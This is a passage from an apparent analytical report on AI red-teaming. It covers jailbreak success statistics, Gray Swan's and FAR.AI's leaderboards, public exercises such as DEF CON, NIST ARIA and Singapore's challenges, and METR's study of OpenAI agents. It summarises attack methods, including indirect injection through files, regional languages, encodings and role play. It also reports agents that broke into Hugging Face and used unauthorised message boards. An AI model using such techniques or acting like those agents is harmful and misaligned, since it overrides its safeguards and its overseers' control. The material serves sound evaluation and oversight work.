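| 50 | 51% | 69% | 95% |
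| 100 | 76% | 90% | 99.7% |

Neon is about four times as easy to break as Astra in one attempt, less than twice as easy in 50, and about a third easier in 100. Anyone who says how much safer one model is than another therefore has to specify the number of attempts.

The attempts are unlikely to be independent, however. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 attacks once each and 1.4 per cent succeed. At least three different situations could produce that rate. If every attack has a 1.4 per cent chance of working, about 51 per cent of them will work at least once in 50 tries. If 100 of them work 14 per cent of the time and the rest never do, only about 10 per cent will. If 14 always work and the other 986 never do, repeating them makes no difference and the figure stays at 1.4 per cent.

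In Microsoft's experiments with Llama 2, making the model's word choices more random barely changed the average success rate for a single reply, except at the highest settings. But more requests went from having almost no chance of success to having a small one, and the chance of at least one success in 49 replies rose considerably.

If an attacker only repeats a fixed set of attacks, the formula gives the highest success rate consistent with the one-attempt average. A real attacker may do better by learning from each refusal, or worse if the company suspends the account after the third suspicious message. The 51 and 95 per cent figures therefore show how quickly small risks can add up, but they don't predict how often real attackers will succeed.

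Counting attempts per success avoids assuming that attempts are independent. At Gray Swan's rates, testers made about 71 attempts for every break of Astra and 18 for every break of Neon. For tests of ability, OpenAI similarly recommends reporting the expected cost of each success as well as the success rate within a fixed budget.

### The 2025 agent challenge

A large public contest shows how much a model's average success rate can differ from its resistance to determined attackers. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and Gray Swan invited people to attack AI agents, which are models that can use tools as well as write replies. The agents worked in 44 simulated settings, including as a medical clerk that must not reveal other patients' records and as a drug seller that must not overcharge for insulin. The organisers hid the names of the 22 underlying models during the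 contest and offered $171,800 in prizes. Automated judges assessed each attempt, and institute staff reviewed appeals.

Gray Swan (2025) reported 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successful breaks, a success rate of about 3.5 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning had the lowest break rate, at 1.47 per cent, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had the highest, at 6.49 per cent. Seven models remained anonymous at their developers' request, so outsiders can't reproduce those results or use them to choose a model.

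Participants broke every model on all 44 behaviours, even the model with the lowest rate. The top five participants each had exactly 924 unique breaks, so the organisers ranked them by speed. The tie suggests that they had run out of things to break, and 21 models with 44 behaviours each would give 924. The average rate includes beginners and failed experiments, so it is a poor guide to what the best attackers could do.

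The final paper, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), separates direct attacks from indirect ones. In a direct attack, the user tries to persuade the agent. In an indirect attack, an attacker hides instructions in outside material that the agent will read, such as a log file, and the user may not know they are there. Direct attacks succeeded 5.7 per cent of the time and indirect ones 27.1 per cent. The indirect rate matters more to any company that lets an agent read emails from strangers.

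The same table gives an overall success rate of 12.7 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the contest's 3.5 per cent. No model had a rate above 6.49 per cent, so no average of those rates could be as high as 12.7. The researchers may have averaged across behaviours without weighting by the number of attempts. Suppose people break one behaviour 9 times in 900 attempts and another 30 times in 100. The pooled rate is 3.9 per cent, but the average of the two rates is 15.5. Either calculation can be reasonable, but the table doesn't show which one the researchers used, so someone trying to reproduce the overall figure could get a result that is a third or a quarter of the published one.

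After the contest, the researchers selected 4,700 strong attacks and tried them on 19 models. With one query per behaviour, the attacks succeeded on 20 to 60 per cent of the behaviours, depending on the model. With ten queries, the success rate approached 100 per cent for most models. These rates are much higher than in the contest because the researchers had chosen attacks that had already worked. They show what an attacker with a good collection of attacks could do, and are not evidence that the models had become weaker.

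Many attacks also worked on models other than the ones they were written for, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, which weren't in the contest. Attacks that beat the more robust models transferred best. Models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses, and more capable models weren't consistently harder to break. A second team may therefore be able to confirm a weakness without access to the original model, although it shouldn't expect the same success rate.

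### Secret tests and two leaderboards

Gray Swan keeps the tracker's test items private so that they stay out of training data. This is a good reason, since developers can train on a public test, as they could on Anthropic's 2022 attacks. But it also means outsiders can't make the checks that the Microsoft researchers recommend. They can't read the prompts to see whether each request is harmful, or compare the judge's errors on Astra and Neon. They have to trust Gray Swan, which sells testing to some of the companies it ranks.

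The attacks may also be less secret from some developers than from others. Gray Swan takes some of the attacks for its tests from its public contests, and it gave the full attack data from the 2025 challenge to the laboratories that co-sponsored it. Sponsors, but not other developers, could therefore train their models on attacks that resemble the tracker's. There is no evidence that this has changed a ranking, but an outsider would find it difficult to rule out.

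The organisers of a later Gray Swan contest on indirect attacks shared more, though not everything. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a test set of 2,679 successful attacks on 41 behaviours. The organisers did not publish the full set, but they released the testing software and a selection of attacks on open-weight models, and offered to run the full test on request. They gave each participating laboratory the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gave the British and American government institutes all the contest data. Researchers can therefore inspect the software and try new attacks with it, and the two institutes can check the original results.

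FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, launched a leaderboard in July 2026. For it, Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques from papers, code repositories, online forums and their own work, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. Software assembled 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. The team tested each attack on requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive and cyber attacks. To save money, they first tried each one on eight requests per area, and only those that did well enough went on to 24 and then 72. They called an attack a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the 72 requests in any one area.

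Of the 1,000 random attacks, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 18 were for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none were for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers estimated that finding a universal jailbreak by random search would cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Of the red-teamer's 500 attacks, 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 231 were for Gemini. Expertise therefore raised the success rate about 12-fold for Grok and 26-fold for Gemini.

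In its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI says the tests took place "under identical conditions", but the technical report lists some differences. The team tested Gemini two weeks before the other three models and with a shorter limit on replies. In the first round, Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol used medium reasoning, while Grok and Gemini used high. The team expected more reasoning to make a model harder to break, so this difference should have worked against Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that did best. The shorter limit may have cut off fewer than 0.1 per cent of replies. Neither the reasoning levels nor the reply limit seems likely to explain the results.

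The automated judge is a bigger source of error. FAR.AI used a small OpenAI model to score the replies in three ways, and its staff labelled 600 replies by hand to check it. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of the replies that weren't jailbreaks and missed 23.6 per cent of those that were. If it missed jailbreaks evenly, an attack that worked on every request would score only about 76 per cent, barely above the cut-off. In biology, where the judge missed 33 per cent, such an attack would score 67 per cent and wouldn't count. The misses can't be quite that even, because the team found ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3. But the true numbers of universal jailbreaks are probably higher than the published ones, and Grok 4.5's zero in biology is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

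The earlier Claude and GPT models in the hand-labelled sample rarely failed, so the sample probably contained too few real jailbreaks to show how often the judge misses them on the strongest models. But the judge would have had to miss a great many jailbreaks to turn a result like Grok's into zero, so it is reasonable to conclude that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood these attacks much better than the other two did. The test doesn't show how useful the harmful replies would have been, since FAR.AI didn't check whether their instructions were correct. It also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, and these can work better against strong safeguards.

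The two leaderboards' headline results have no models in common. Gray Swan's front page gives chemical results for GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon, all from November 2026, and FAR.AI tested none of these in July. Readers can compare only the developers, and OpenAI's models did better than Google's on both leaderboards. This agreement is weak support for either leaderboard, because two unrelated rankings of two companies would agree half the time and both companies had released new models between the tests.

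The two groups could test the same models and rank them differently without either being wrong. Suppose testers try 100 attacks on 100 requests. On one model, each attack works on six requests. On another, six attacks work on every request and the other 94 never work. Both models have a 6 per cent success rate, but the first has no universal jailbreaks and the second has six. Gray Swan's measure suits someone who wants to know how often a typical attack in its test succeeds, while FAR.AI's suits someone worried that an attacker will find one method and reuse it. A fair test of agreement would run both sets of attacks on the same models in the same week and score the replies both ways.

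### A proposal for tiered reproducibility

The private test sets leave readers with a choice between accepting a result on trust and ignoring it. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, proposed a way out in May 2026. They observe that researchers usually have to share more evidence when they make more important claims, but that in AI safety the reverse is often true. They want NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to limit what a paper may conclude according to how much others can check. Authors would list their safety claims and assign each to one of three tiers:

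1. Public. Authors release the prompts, code, scoring rules and model version, and anyone can rerun the test. The claim then carries the weight of an ordinary scientific result.
2. Controlled. Publication would be risky, so authors show the material to a confidential panel or approved auditors. They publish a summary and explain what they left out. The claim can have strong but qualified support.
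3. Restricted. Even confidential review is impossible. Authors may mention the result as context, but can't use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release.

Authors would also have to describe the version of the system they tested, the test environment, the components used, and the remaining uncertainty. In the first year, the conference would only add questions to its existing checklist. A panel of five to seven academics and staff from government AI safety institutes would then review up to five papers per conference. In the third year, papers would carry labels showing how far others had checked them, and the organisers could reject papers that abused the scheme.

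FAR.AI's report comes close to the controlled tier. It includes the method and the judge's error rates but leaves out details of successful attacks. FAR.AI offers the full version to governments, developers and established security researchers, and it showed the report to the companies before publication so that they could correct factual errors. The report lacks a public statement from an independent reviewer who has examined the evidence and found it adequate. A government institute could provide that statement, but a company named in the report couldn't.

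It is harder to say whether the proposal covers the tracker. The proposal applies only when someone uses a result to argue that a model is safe enough, and a figure of 1.4 per cent is not by itself such an argument. If OpenAI cited the figure as a reason for releasing Astra, the proposal would apply, and the figure could serve only as context unless outsiders had reviewed the test items in confidence. That seems about right for a release decision, although a customer choosing between two chatbots might sensibly give the figure more weight.

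The proposal also doesn't quite fit Gray Swan's reason for secrecy. The controlled tier is for material whose release would create risks to safety, security, privacy or legal interests. Attacks that seek help with chemical weapons clearly qualify. But the tracker also measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, and publishing those tasks might make the test useless for future models without endangering anyone. The simplest remedy would be to accept the risk of contaminating the test as a reason for confidential review, perhaps on condition that the testers publish items once they stop using them.

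Vishwarupe and colleagues anticipate several objections. One is that companies might publish elsewhere to avoid the rules. They reply that companies want the credibility of peer review, but this is less persuasive for leaderboards, which reach the public without any conference. Another is that the few qualified reviewers often have ties to the companies. The proposal would exclude panel members who had worked with a paper's authors in the previous five years. For a Gray Swan paper, that might rule out some of the people best placed to review it, such as UK AI Security Institute staff who had worked on the 2025 challenge.

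Capacity would be a more immediate problem. The panel would review at most five papers per conference, but Gray Swan published reports on five new models between 10 and 18 November 2026. Reviewers could keep up only by approving the method once and then checking results occasionally.

To detect bias in Gray Swan's judge, the reviewers would also have to read some of the prompts and label a sample of each model's replies themselves. If the judge favoured one company's models, rerunning the test with the same prompts and judge would reproduce the biased score.

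## Running a public exercise: the record of Humane Intelligence

When test sets are private, most people have to rely on someone else's account of how a model behaved. In a public exercise they can attack the model themselves, though someone still has to choose the tasks, persuade developers to supply models and decide what to publish. Humane Intelligence, an American nonprofit, has helped run several of the largest public exercises. Its partners have included technology companies and the governments of the United States and Singapore, and these partners have made very different decisions about what to publish.

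Besides red-teaming events, Humane Intelligence has run bias bounties, in which researchers and affected communities look for bias in AI systems, models and datasets. The last one it hosted itself closed in November 2025. It also has a web application for red teaming, launched earlier that year. Humane Intelligence records in *Our History & Milestones* that its founder, Rumman Chowdhury, stepped down as chief executive in 2025 and formed a public benefit corporation, also called Humane Intelligence. Mala Kumar took over the nonprofit as interim executive director. Aspen Digital, in *Mala Kumar*, lists Kumar as executive director and notes that Kumar previously oversaw the team behind the first AI safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium.

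Readers of a recent report "by Humane Intelligence" therefore have to check whether it comes from the nonprofit or the company. The exercises described here that Humane Intelligence helped run all took place before the split. The nonprofit is now raising money for its application and for future bounties and events. It needs companies to lend it models and governments to support its events, so it can't set the terms of publication alone.

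### DEF CON 2023

In August 2023, Humane Intelligence, AI Village and SeedAI invited visitors to the DEF CON hacker convention to attack language models from eight companies. Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages* notes that Scale AI built the testing platform. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, count 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations over two and a half days. SeedAI flew in 220 students from 18 states.

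Participants chose from 21 challenges, such as extracting a hidden credit card number, getting a model to do a sum wrongly, or persuading an AI systems administrator to give them privileges they shouldn't have. The organisers tied each challenge to a principle in the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Several challenges asked for false information that graders could check against Wikipedia. This presumably made grading quicker, but these challenges left out errors about people and events that Wikipedia doesn't cover.

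Participants who thought they had succeeded submitted the conversation for grading. Graders accepted 2,702 of the 6,384 submissions. The slides give the acceptance rate as 45.39 per cent, but those counts give 42.3 per cent. The higher figure would be right if the calculation left out about 430 submissions that were still ungraded. The slides also report an average of 3.82 conversations per person, but 17,469 conversations divided by 2,244 people is about 7.8. Readers can spot these discrepancies only because the organisers published the counts.

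People submitted only the conversations they thought had worked, so the acceptance rate doesn't measure how often the models failed. About 15 per cent of all conversations led to an accepted submission, but even that figure combines easy challenges with hard ones, and practised hackers with people who had never tried to break a chatbot.

Letting people choose their own challenges also produced uneven coverage. The credit card challenge drew 2,350 conversations, while the one on false information about citizens' rights drew 275. Only 191 conversations, or about 24 per model if they were spread evenly, dealt with "overcorrection", in which a model answers similar questions inconsistently because it is overly cautious about offending a minority group. The exercise therefore produced much more evidence about whether models keep a credit card number secret than about whether they misinform citizens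 about their rights.

A fuller report followed in 2024, and OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces its executive summary. The most successful attacks were hard to distinguish from ordinary use. Participants asked for stories or role play, or claimed authority on a subject until the model agreed with them. The report infers that innocent users might get wrong answers in the same way, by telling a model what they already believe. It also finds that the models generally matched the harmfulness of what users wrote and did not make them more extreme.

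The published conversations have no vendor labels, so a reader can see that a model praised a human rights abuse, but not whose model it was. There was a good reason to omit the labels: some companies had supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied whole systems with extra safety layers. A ranking would have penalised companies for lending their least protected models. Anonymity presumably also made it easier to recruit eight companies, many of them competitors, for the first event of its kind.

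But the missing model labels make the data much less useful to readers. The 2,702 accepted submissions average about 338 per model, which could come from eight equally weak models, or from four with about 75 failures each and four with about 600. A buyer can't use the data to avoid the weak ones, and nobody outside the companies can check later whether a particular model has improved. The finding about extremism is also hard to check, because good results from seven models could hide bad results from one.

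The organisers could have given each system a code letter and noted whether it included extra safety layers. Readers could then have compared the systems without learning their names, although a model's style might have revealed its maker. The 2024 DEF CON bounty that McGregor and colleagues describe avoided the problem by testing one named model.

People from Humane Intelligence, Cohere and Google wrote the report and sent it to their civil society, government and corporate partners for review before publication. They say they did the analysis independently. The Cohere and Google staff knew how developers test models, which probably improved the report, but their employers were among the companies whose models were tested. If those authors couldn't see which model produced which text, they would have had little chance to favour their own company's. The executive summary doesn't cover this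 or what changes the partners asked for.

The report calls the dataset "semi-public" but also says it is available on GitHub. Outsiders can therefore regrade the conversations and dispute the report's conclusions about language models in general, but they can't check any claim about a particular company.

### NIST's ARIA pilot

The next large exercise was part of the pilot of ARIA, a programme in which the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests AI applications with fixed prompts, ordinary users and red teamers. Humane Intelligence helped run the red teaming. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' account, reports that any US resident aged 18 or over could enrol in the online event in September and October 2024, and that 457 people did. It doesn't give the number who went on to attack a model or how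 often they succeeded.

The red teamers had three tasks. They tried to make a television guide reveal plots, much as the testers did with ShelfBot. They also tried to get a meal planner to ignore users' allergies and other requirements, and a travel assistant to describe places or routes that don't exist. According to the instructions, which NIST (2025) later published in full, spoilers stand in for personal, proprietary and dangerous information.

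Using TV spoilers as a stand-in for dangerous information lets members of the public attack a system freely and lets the organisers publish everything about the task. But developers work hard to stop models from explaining how to build weapons and have little reason to stop them from spoiling *Friends*, the series used in NIST's fixed prompts, so a model that gives away an ending may still withhold dangerous information.

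NIST also counted it as a failure when an application withheld information it was allowed to give. A television guide that refused to discuss television would have done badly, though many red-team exercises would have given it a perfect score.

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), NIST's report on the pilot, describes seven applications from five organisations. Annotators read 508 dialogues from the three kinds of testing. Asked whether an application had broken its rules, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and couldn't tell 111 times. The violation rate was 29 per cent, excluding the undecided answers. A second set of judgements, which NIST calls "calibrated", has 49 violations and 218 non-violations, a rate of 18 per cent. Neither figure is an attack success rate, because both include fixed prompts and ordinary users as well as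 red teamers.

The most interesting results are three worked examples, in which NIST scored applications from 0 to 10, with higher scores indicating more risk. NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other, because each had a different task. But one can look at how the three kinds of testing compare for a single application:

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teamers | Ordinary users | Overall |
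|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, meals | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

For each application, the overall score matches the worst of the three results, and that result came from a different kind of testing each time. The meal planner scored much worse on a short list of prepared prompts, including one about a nut allergy, than it did with people trying to break it. The scores combine different questions, including questionnaires for the human testers, and three examples are too few for a general rule. But these examples are a reason not to assume that a crowd of attackers will find the worst problems on its own.

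An outsider can reuse NIST's prompts, instructions and questionnaires on another application. Checking the original results is harder, because the report identifies the example applications only by letter and the dialogues seem to have stayed private. NIST's *AI Evaluations* had promised output data from all three kinds of testing after the pilot. In June 2026, NIST's resource page, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, listed planning documents, software and workshop material, but no dialogue data. The programme continues, and NIST's publications list includes an ARIA planning manual dated September 2026.

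Humane Intelligence was not entirely an outsider here either. *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) lists Chowdhury as a co-author and NIST associate, so the head of the organisation that helped run the red teaming had also helped design the evaluation.

### The CAMLIS exercise and its unpublished report

Humane Intelligence followed the ARIA pilot with a harder, in-person exercise from 24 to 26 October 2024, alongside CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security, in Arlington, Virginia. Kennedy and colleagues write that it drew its red teamers from the 30 highest scorers in the pilot and split them into two teams. Four companies had applied to have their products tested.

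The teams attacked the products in six risk categories taken from NIST AI 600-1, the agency's guide to the risks of generative AI. They also assessed whether the guide was useful for red teaming.

The teams wrote a report, but it never appeared. A participant confirms this in the blog post *unofficial publication* (2025), adds that "it was January 2025", the month Donald Trump returned to the presidency, and invites readers to draw their own conclusions. The story became widely known in August 2025 through a WIRED investigation, which The Decoder summarises in *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*.

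According to WIRED's investigation, the participants found 139 new ways to get around the systems' safeguards. The targets were Meta's Llama model, the AI modelling platform Anote, Synthesia's avatar generator and a security system from Robust Intelligence, which is now part of Cisco. Red teamers who asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati got Llama to give information about joining terrorist groups. Participants also got other systems to reveal personal data or help with cyberattacks. They found some categories in NIST's guide too vague to be useful.

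Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials held the report back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST staff member said that publishing such work had been very difficult even under President Biden, and compared it to the suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. One participant suspected hostility to work on diversity, equity and inclusion. Another theory was that the government had become more interested in whether AI could help people make weapons of mass destruction. NIST and its parent, the Department of Commerce, declined to comment.

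The evidence that the report went unpublished is strong, since a participant says so publicly and under no obvious pressure. The evidence about the reason is weaker because the explanations come from unnamed people, some of whom were guessing. The remark about the Biden years also suggests that the change of president may not have been the only obstacle. NIST did publish its report on the ARIA pilot in November 2025, under Trump, so the administration hadn't suppressed the whole programme. But that report was about spoilers and recipes and left out the applications' names, so it was much less likely to annoy anyone than one about disinformation and well-known companies' products.

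The administration's AI action plan of July 2025 had called for the same kind of red teaming, though the administration had not endorsed the report. The plan also called for revising NIST's framework to remove terms such as "misinformation".

The full report does not appear to have been published since. It wasn't on NIST's ARIA page in June 2026. Kennedy and colleagues, who include Humane Intelligence staff, describe the exercise's design in their October 2025 paper but give no results. They still refer to "an undisclosed U.S. government partner", although WIRED had connected the exercise to NIST two months earlier.

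Without the report, the number 139 is almost meaningless. If the same request worked on Llama in both Marathi and Gujarati, the teams may have counted that as one method or two. Outsiders can't tell how many attempts the teams made, how serious the failures were, or which product had most of them. The companies could start on repairs because their representatives attended the event, but other developers and people using copies of Llama got no details until a journalist obtained some ten months later.

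Some of the attacks may have been too dangerous to publish in full. That can't explain withholding the criticism of the risk guide, which would not have helped an attacker and could have helped every organisation that relies on the guide. Before the exercise, a nonprofit working with a government could ask for a written agreement that sets a publication date, lists what either side may remove, and lets the nonprofit publish the rest if the government does nothing. The government might refuse, but the nonprofit would learn that before its volunteers had done the work.

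### Singapore's two challenges

Singapore published much more. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) worked with Humane Intelligence in late 2024 on an exercise about cultural bias in Asian languages. Institutes in nine countries, from India to Japan, found experts for the organisers in subjects such as linguistics and sociology. Before testing anything, these experts met online to decide which stereotypes mattered most in their countries. India's group added caste to the list of priorities, and South Korea's added physical appearance.

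IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) gives results for two rounds. In November, 54 experts came to Singapore and flagged 2,209 replies as biased, of which trained annotators accepted 1,335. In December, 308 people took part online over 12 days and flagged 3,104 replies, of which annotators accepted 1,887. The acceptance rates were nearly identical, at 60 and 61 per cent. The online participants were therefore about as good as the invited experts at recognising what the annotators would count as bias, although the experts were much more productive. They averaged about 25 accepted replies each in half a day, against six for each online participant. (IMDA puts the experts' average at about 30, which doesn't fit its own counts.)

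The organisers asked people to write as ordinary, well-meaning users would, and flattering questions worked particularly well. For example, models would name the South Korean province with the prettiest people, though they might have declined to say where the ugliest live.

IMDA calls its figures indicative, and several of them depend on how the exercise was designed. In the November round, 86 per cent of the successes took a single prompt, but the organisers had designed the scoring to encourage single prompts because they are easier to turn into an automated test. Gender bias accounted for 26 per cent of successes, more than any other category, but each country tested only the categories its experts had chosen, so the figure depends partly on how many chose gender. In their work on instructions, Feffer and colleagues call the range of risks that an exercise covers "a design decision rather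 than a discovery", which the Singapore results illustrate.

The best-known result is that 69 per cent of successful attempts were in regional languages and 31 per cent in English. IMDA takes this as an indication that safeguards are weaker outside English, but acknowledges that the red teamers' fluency had some influence. These percentages are shares of all successes, so they do not show how often attempts in each language succeeded. If people had also made 69 per cent of all their attempts in regional languages, the models would have failed equally often in regional languages and English.

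IMDA hid the models' identities from the red teamers so that reputation wouldn't influence them, but named all four in the report: Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya 23 and Singapore's own SEA-LION. DEF CON's organisers could have done the same if the companies had agreed. IMDA also published its guides for red teamers and annotators, so another country can repeat the exercise. However, its headline figures pool the four models, so they don't show which model was most biased.

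Singapore held a second challenge in January 2026, with 14 countries and a local security company, Terra Systems, in place of Humane Intelligence. More than 80 invited red teamers tried to extract secrets from simulated applications, each built on one of two open models. They had seven tasks in English and the same seven in a regional language. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) calculates success rates from the number of attempts, which fixes the main weakness of the earlier comparison:

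| Type of attack | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting differences between languages | 48% | 59% |
| Unusual spellings or encodings | 22% | 53% |
| Social and cultural pressure | 38% | 26% |
| Disguising the request as another task | 46% | 47% |

IMDA concludes that safeguards for English don't protect users of other languages. The figures for unusual spellings strongly support this, and the comparisons between languages partly support it. Disguised requests worked about equally well in English and the other languages, and social pressure worked better in English. The regional figures are also averages across countries that used different models, and anyone who solved a task in one language would have found it easier in the other. The results section doesn't give the number of attempts, so readers can't calculate a margin of error for each rate.

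Every participant solved at least one task in each language, but only six solved all 14. The same prompt sometimes produced a leak and sometimes a refusal, and IMDA advises developers not to treat one refusal as proof that an application is secure.

### The case for public exercises, and the criticisms

Kennedy and colleagues argue that members of a company's own red team may know too much about the system, tend to look for harms that developers have already named, and are rarely diverse enough to notice other harms. A public exercise can draw on a whole country. Chowdhury made a similar argument to ITPro Today after Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report red-team results to the government. Chowdhury welcomed the rule but thought public events added a wider range of perspectives than a typical professional team has.

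Singapore's exercise is the best evidence for this. A red team in California might have thought of caste, but probably not of asking which Korean province has the prettiest people, and few teams could judge the answers in nine languages. This is evidence that local experts help, but not necessarily that the general public does. Testing the broader claim would require giving a professional team and a public group the same model and the same number of hours. Neither DEF CON nor Singapore included that comparison, and NIST's meal planner did worst when tested with a prepared list of prompts.

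The second argument is that civil society should keep its "agenda-setting power" over AI, a phrase Kennedy and colleagues take from UNESCO. They also think that partnership with a public body makes an exercise serve the public better. The public's influence over the agenda varied a great deal between exercises. At DEF CON, participants chose among 21 challenges that the organisers had written. In the ARIA pilot, NIST wrote the scenarios. Singapore was the only exercise in which the red teamers helped decide beforehand what would count as a problem, and they were invited specialists. The public never saw the results from CAMLIS, apparently because of the partnership with a public body.

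Such exercises also help smaller companies, which often build on someone else's model and can't afford a red team. At CAMLIS, these companies could get experienced attackers to work on their products. An exercise can make a product safer even if its results are never published, although customers then can't tell whether it did.

The most detailed criticism is in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Data & Society, a research institute in New York, and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. It draws on 26 interviews and three public events. The researchers support public participation, but want it to build awareness of how AI systems fail and to start from communities' own concerns. They ask who gets to define a problem, and whether a public exercise protects the public or merely uses it.

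At DEF CON, the three winners each received a graphics card worth $4,500, and the other 2,241 participants received no prize. The companies got thousands of attacks on their models, and the 2024 report suggests that vendors use the data as a benchmark. People queued for the chance to take part, and anyone may use the data, but participants can't match it to a specific model as each company can with its own. Publishing the model names would have made the exchange more equal, and so would paying for good findings, as the 2024 event did.

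Singh and colleagues also object that red teaming usually begins after a company has built its system. ARIA's volunteers could show that a meal planner failed to account for an allergy, but nobody asked them whether people with allergies should rely on a chatbot. Organisers might answer that no single method can do everything, and that a public failure may persuade a company to reconsider the product. That depends on someone having the authority and money to act on the finding, which a weekend event does not provide.

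In their 2024 review, Feffer and colleagues were harsher, arguing that public talk of red teaming did more to reassure regulators than to solve anything. The DEF CON event, with its long queue and a visit from the president's science adviser, is open to that charge. But the organisers didn't present the models as safe afterwards, and CyberScoop reported that the event had revealed wide gaps in the models' safeguards.

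If the aim is to teach people how these systems fail, the usual counts of conversations and accepted submissions measure the wrong thing. They don't show whether the 220 students at DEF CON became better at recognising a confident wrong answer. An organiser could find out cheaply by having participants judge the same short set of chatbot replies before and after the event.

Cost may limit public exercises more than any of these objections. After the first challenge, IMDA found human red teaming and annotation so demanding that it began looking for ways to automate the work, using participants' prompts to build benchmarks. Of the 228 exercises and methods in Feffer and colleagues' 2026 review, 190 were already automated. People still have to tell an automated red team what to look for, and an official in Singapore might not have thought of caste. It may therefore make sense to spend a limited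 budget on the workshops where people choose the risks, and to automate more of the prompt writing.

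## Judging the outside evaluator

Most readers of a red-team report will never test the model themselves, so they rely on whoever did. An outside evaluator has less reason than the developer to hide bad news. But it usually needs the developer's permission to see anything that isn't public, and some evaluators also need the developer's money. To judge how much this matters, a reader can ask who paid, who chose the tests, what access the evaluator had and for how long, who could edit or block the report, and whether the evaluator also sells to the developer.

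### Six questions about METR's visit to OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answers most of these questions openly, which is rare. The 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues scored contained almost nothing about how organisations chose and paid their testers. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three researchers study the agents' behaviour at its offices. Two came from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

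METR didn't charge OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It didn't profit from this, because it used the models to analyse OpenAI's data. Still, a nonprofit would struggle to investigate an incident of this size if the developer refused to supply the computing power. OpenAI also hired a commercial security company, CrowdStrike. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the outside advisers' job as validating key findings and helping to identify improvements. A firm that helps to identify improvements is poorly placed to judge them afterwards.

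OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had proposed in an earlier post about investigating such incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the hacking test had contributed to the agents' misbehaviour. That is a fair question, though a yes would move some blame from the model to the test. The agreement left out three other topics from METR's post: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the planned repairs.

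OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI itself says that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise its systems after 13 July.

The researchers had unusually deep access. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. But they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to request each dataset. They also couldn't question the model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had shut down.

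The original plan allowed two days on site. For their first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out in a draft that its data was incomplete, OpenAI invited the researchers back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, found with a simple search for agents that used the message board. The third visit brought the total to six days and let METR correct some mistakes. For example, METR had thought that "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a stage of a project, but it was the name of an agent. If the investigation had ended after two days, its conclusions would have depended on a sample chosen by the company under investigation.

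OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, and it suggested other changes. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the others. In return, METR could describe the terms of the visit and state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without acknowledgement, and it stated that OpenAI had not.

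METR acknowledges in a footnote that the researchers knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of its decisions during drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. Few conflict-of-interest forms would have revealed this less formal pressure, since METR had taken no fee.

METR takes no compensation for its model evaluations, but other evaluators have products to sell. Apollo Research, which OpenAI chose in November 2026 as one of its outside assessors, promotes a product called Watcher on the same web page as its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). This doesn't show that Apollo's findings are biased, but a reader would want to know whether the developer being evaluated is or might become a customer.

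### What METR could confirm and what it took on trust

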